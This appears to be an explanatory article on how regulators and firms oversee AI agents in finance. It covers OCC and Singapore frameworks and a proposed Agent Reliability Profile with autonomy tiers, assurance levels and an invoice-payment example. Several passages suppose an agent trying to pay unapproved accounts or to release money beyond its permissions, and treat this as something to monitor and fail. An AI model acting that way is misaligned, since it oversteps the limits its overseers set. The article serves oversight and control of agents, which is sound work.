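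The OCC, which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In mid-May, the law firm Orrick (2026) described this request for information as still planned, and news coverage since then gives no sign that it has appeared.

### What examiners look at now

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework bases the strength of a bank's controls on the harm an agent could do, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps with internal drafts.

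Monitoring under the framework may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, a bank could show an examiner its agent's overall error rate and the number of times the agent tried to send money to an unapproved account.

This fills part of the gap, since banks can now see what OCC examiners may ask about. But the framework creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published separate questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners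 get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

Singapore's financial regulator has focused on the moment when an agent acts. Hsu and colleagues describe a model that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published with industry partners in July 2026. In this model, software checks the agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and the risk limits before an action goes ahead, and it keeps a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. These checks can stop a payment above the agent's limit, but they would not stop the agent from recording a permitted payment in the wrong year.

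### A claim that tests can disprove

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in their September 2026 draft. Hsu formerly led the OCC as acting comptroller. A profile makes one claim, which is that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. They write this scope as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

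D is the deployment, meaning one agent as one institution has set it up. T is the autonomy tier and O is the operating domain, which includes the type of work, the data, the customers and the country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the set of controls. The full profile adds the evidence, the minimum results (floors), the period for which the claim holds, and who issued it.

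Each part of the claim has a test that could disprove it. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps working on a type of document it should have refused. The action claim fails if the agent's login allows an action on the prohibited list, and the control claim fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system.

There are five autonomy tiers, adapted partly from the levels used for self-driving cars:

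| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests but takes no action | A person is already doing the task | Summarising an earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, when asked | The person using it | Drafting an email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person approving | Filling in a loan application |
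| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger applies | A person, after a handoff | Closing low-risk trading alerts |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Blocking suspicious card payments |

An agent gets the status U, for unprofiled, when there isn't enough information to classify it. Approval given by reflex doesn't count, so an agent approved that way moves from T2 to T3.

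A higher tier does not always mean more risk. An agent that works alone but can only read files may be safer than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Hsu and colleagues therefore sort actions separately from tiers, into twelve classes ranging from reading data to creating other agents.

A profile also has an assurance level, which describes the quality of its evidence. At Level 1, the institution compiles the claim from its documents and settings without testing the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the scope has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest:

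L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside assessor has tested a bank's permissions and controls (Level 3), the bank has tested the autonomy tier itself (Level 2), and it has only a written description of the operating domain (Level 1). The overall level is 1, the lowest of the three. If the bank then tests how the agent responds to documents from outside that domain, the overall level rises to 2. This rule prevents strong evidence about permissions from hiding a lack of evidence about something else. The levels do not rank agents by accuracy, so an agent with a Level 3 profile may make more mistakes than one with a Level 1 profile.

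### A profile for an invoice-payment agent

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to prepare the simpler ones for payment. Its profile might begin like this:

| Part of the profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T3: the agent processes invoices without individual approval and passes some to staff |
| Operating domain | Invoices in pounds from approved UK suppliers, up to £5,000 each, with a purchase order |
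| Permitted actions | Read documents, match invoices, post entries to the ledger, add invoices to the weekly payment list |
| Prohibited actions | Release money, change supplier records, contact suppliers, create other agents |
| Controls | A login without access to prohibited functions, a £100,000 limit on each payment list, a log of every step |
| Expiry | One month, or sooner after a listed change |

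A finance manager releases the weekly payments but does not recheck each invoice, so the agent is in T3, not T2. The £5,000 limit should apply to the purchase order as well as the invoice. Otherwise, an agent that misread £50,000 as £5,000 would keep an invoice it should have passed on.

The company then sets a minimum for each stratum. It counts an error only if the error changes the amount, the supplier paid, the account, the tax or the accounting period.

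| Stratum | Invoices a month | What the agent does | Floor, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that match the order and receipt | 800 | Posts the invoice | Fewer than 1% wrong |
| Services with clear dates of work | 100 | Posts the invoice in the period when the work took place | Fewer than 5% wrong |
| Cases that need judgement, and unfamiliar documents | 100 | Passes the invoice to staff | Fails to pass on fewer than 5% |

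The agent must also never try to release money or change a supplier's bank details during a test. Even one attempt fails this minimum requirement, whether or not the controls block it.

The company should base the percentages on the harm it can accept. An agent that only just met the first two floors would make about eight errors a month on goods and five on services. At £5,000 each, those errors would total £65,000 a month, or £780,000 a year, which is below a materiality of £1 million. The real effect would probably be much smaller, since few errors would involve the full £5,000 and some would cancel out.

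To test consistency, the company runs 50 invoices with known answers eight times each and requires the agent to get at least 45 of them right all eight times. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each invoice would get about 46 right all eight times, while one with a 97% chance would get about 39. These 400 runs can't replace checks on 400 different invoices, because they cover only 50 invoices.

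The agent passes an invoice to staff if any of these triggers applies:

- The invoice or purchase order exceeds £5,000.
- The bank details differ from the supplier records.
- The order or receipt is missing, or does not match the invoice.
- The dates of work are missing or fall in a financial year that the company has closed.
- The description could support more than one accounting treatment, such as a repair or an improvement.
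- The document type, currency or language was not part of the tests.

Ordinary software can enforce the first three triggers. The others depend partly on the agent noticing a problem, so the company should plant test cases of each kind and count how many reach staff. Hsu and colleagues also recommend measuring how soon a person takes control, what information they receive and what the agent does in the meantime. Here, the agent should keep the invoice off the payment list and send staff the invoice's supporting documents with a note of the steps already taken.

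Finally, the profile lists the changes that require new tests:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A new model version or a new tool | The profile is void until the agent passes all the tests again |
| Permission to release money | The company needs a new profile with stricter controls |
| Invoices from a foreign subsidiary | Staff handle them until the company has tested the agent on them |
| A new accounting policy for repairs | The company retests the invoices it affects |
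| A monthly check that no longer supports a floor | The agent stops posting that kind of invoice |

A listed change should take effect immediately. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank suspends the profile of an agent that investigates payment problems when the supplier releases a new model version, and the bank's governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

### Weaknesses of the proposal

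Nobody has yet shown that these profiles work in practice. Hsu and colleagues circulated theirs as a working draft and report no trial results. They list basic open questions, such as whether different reviewers would assign the same tier to an agent and which measures predict real incidents. They would count the first phase as a success if two institutions described the same deployment in the same words. They suggest stopping later if profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

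The tests could use up much of the time an agent saves. Proving the 1% floor for goods takes at least 299 checks, and the 5% floor for services at least 59. If each check takes as long as processing the invoice by hand, ten minutes for goods and half an hour for services, the company needs about 79 hours. Staff would have needed about 183 hours to process all 900 invoices by hand, so repeating every check each month would take about 43% of that time. Any outside assessor's fee would be extra.

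Even a good agent can fail, because if its true error rate on goods invoices is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, 299 checks will find at least one error nearly four times in five. The company would then have to check more invoices or accept a lower floor. For rare work, a company may be unable to combine a one-month expiry with a high floor. With ten service invoices a month, it would need six months to collect 59 real ones, so it would have to use test cases or let the profile last longer.

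Costs multiply when staff build their own agents, as 20,000 employees do at BNY. Hsu and colleagues suggest a profile for the shared platform, which sets limits that none of its agents can exceed. Each agent still has its own profile, but software can generate much of it from the platform's settings. But a single fault in the platform's controls would invalidate the profile of every agent that depends on them. The platform's profile also covers only what its agents can do, not the quality of their work.

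Minimum pass rates are hardest to justify where experts disagree. Suppose an audit firm requires 90% of an agent's valuations to fall within a range based on professional practice. The ranges that Lu and colleagues built accepted only 80.8% of the professionals' own values, so under those ranges an agent that performed like a typical professional would fail. The result depends on whose judgement set the range, even though the requirement looks objective.

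The invoice profile avoids this by having staff decide the disputed cases and testing only whether the agent passes them on. But accountants may disagree about which cases need judgement, much as the experts in *FDE-Bench* disagreed about whether they had enough information. The company could have two accountants sort the planted invoices separately and use only those they agree on. This would make the test fairer to the agent, but it would leave out the borderline invoices that the agent is most likely to fail to pass on.
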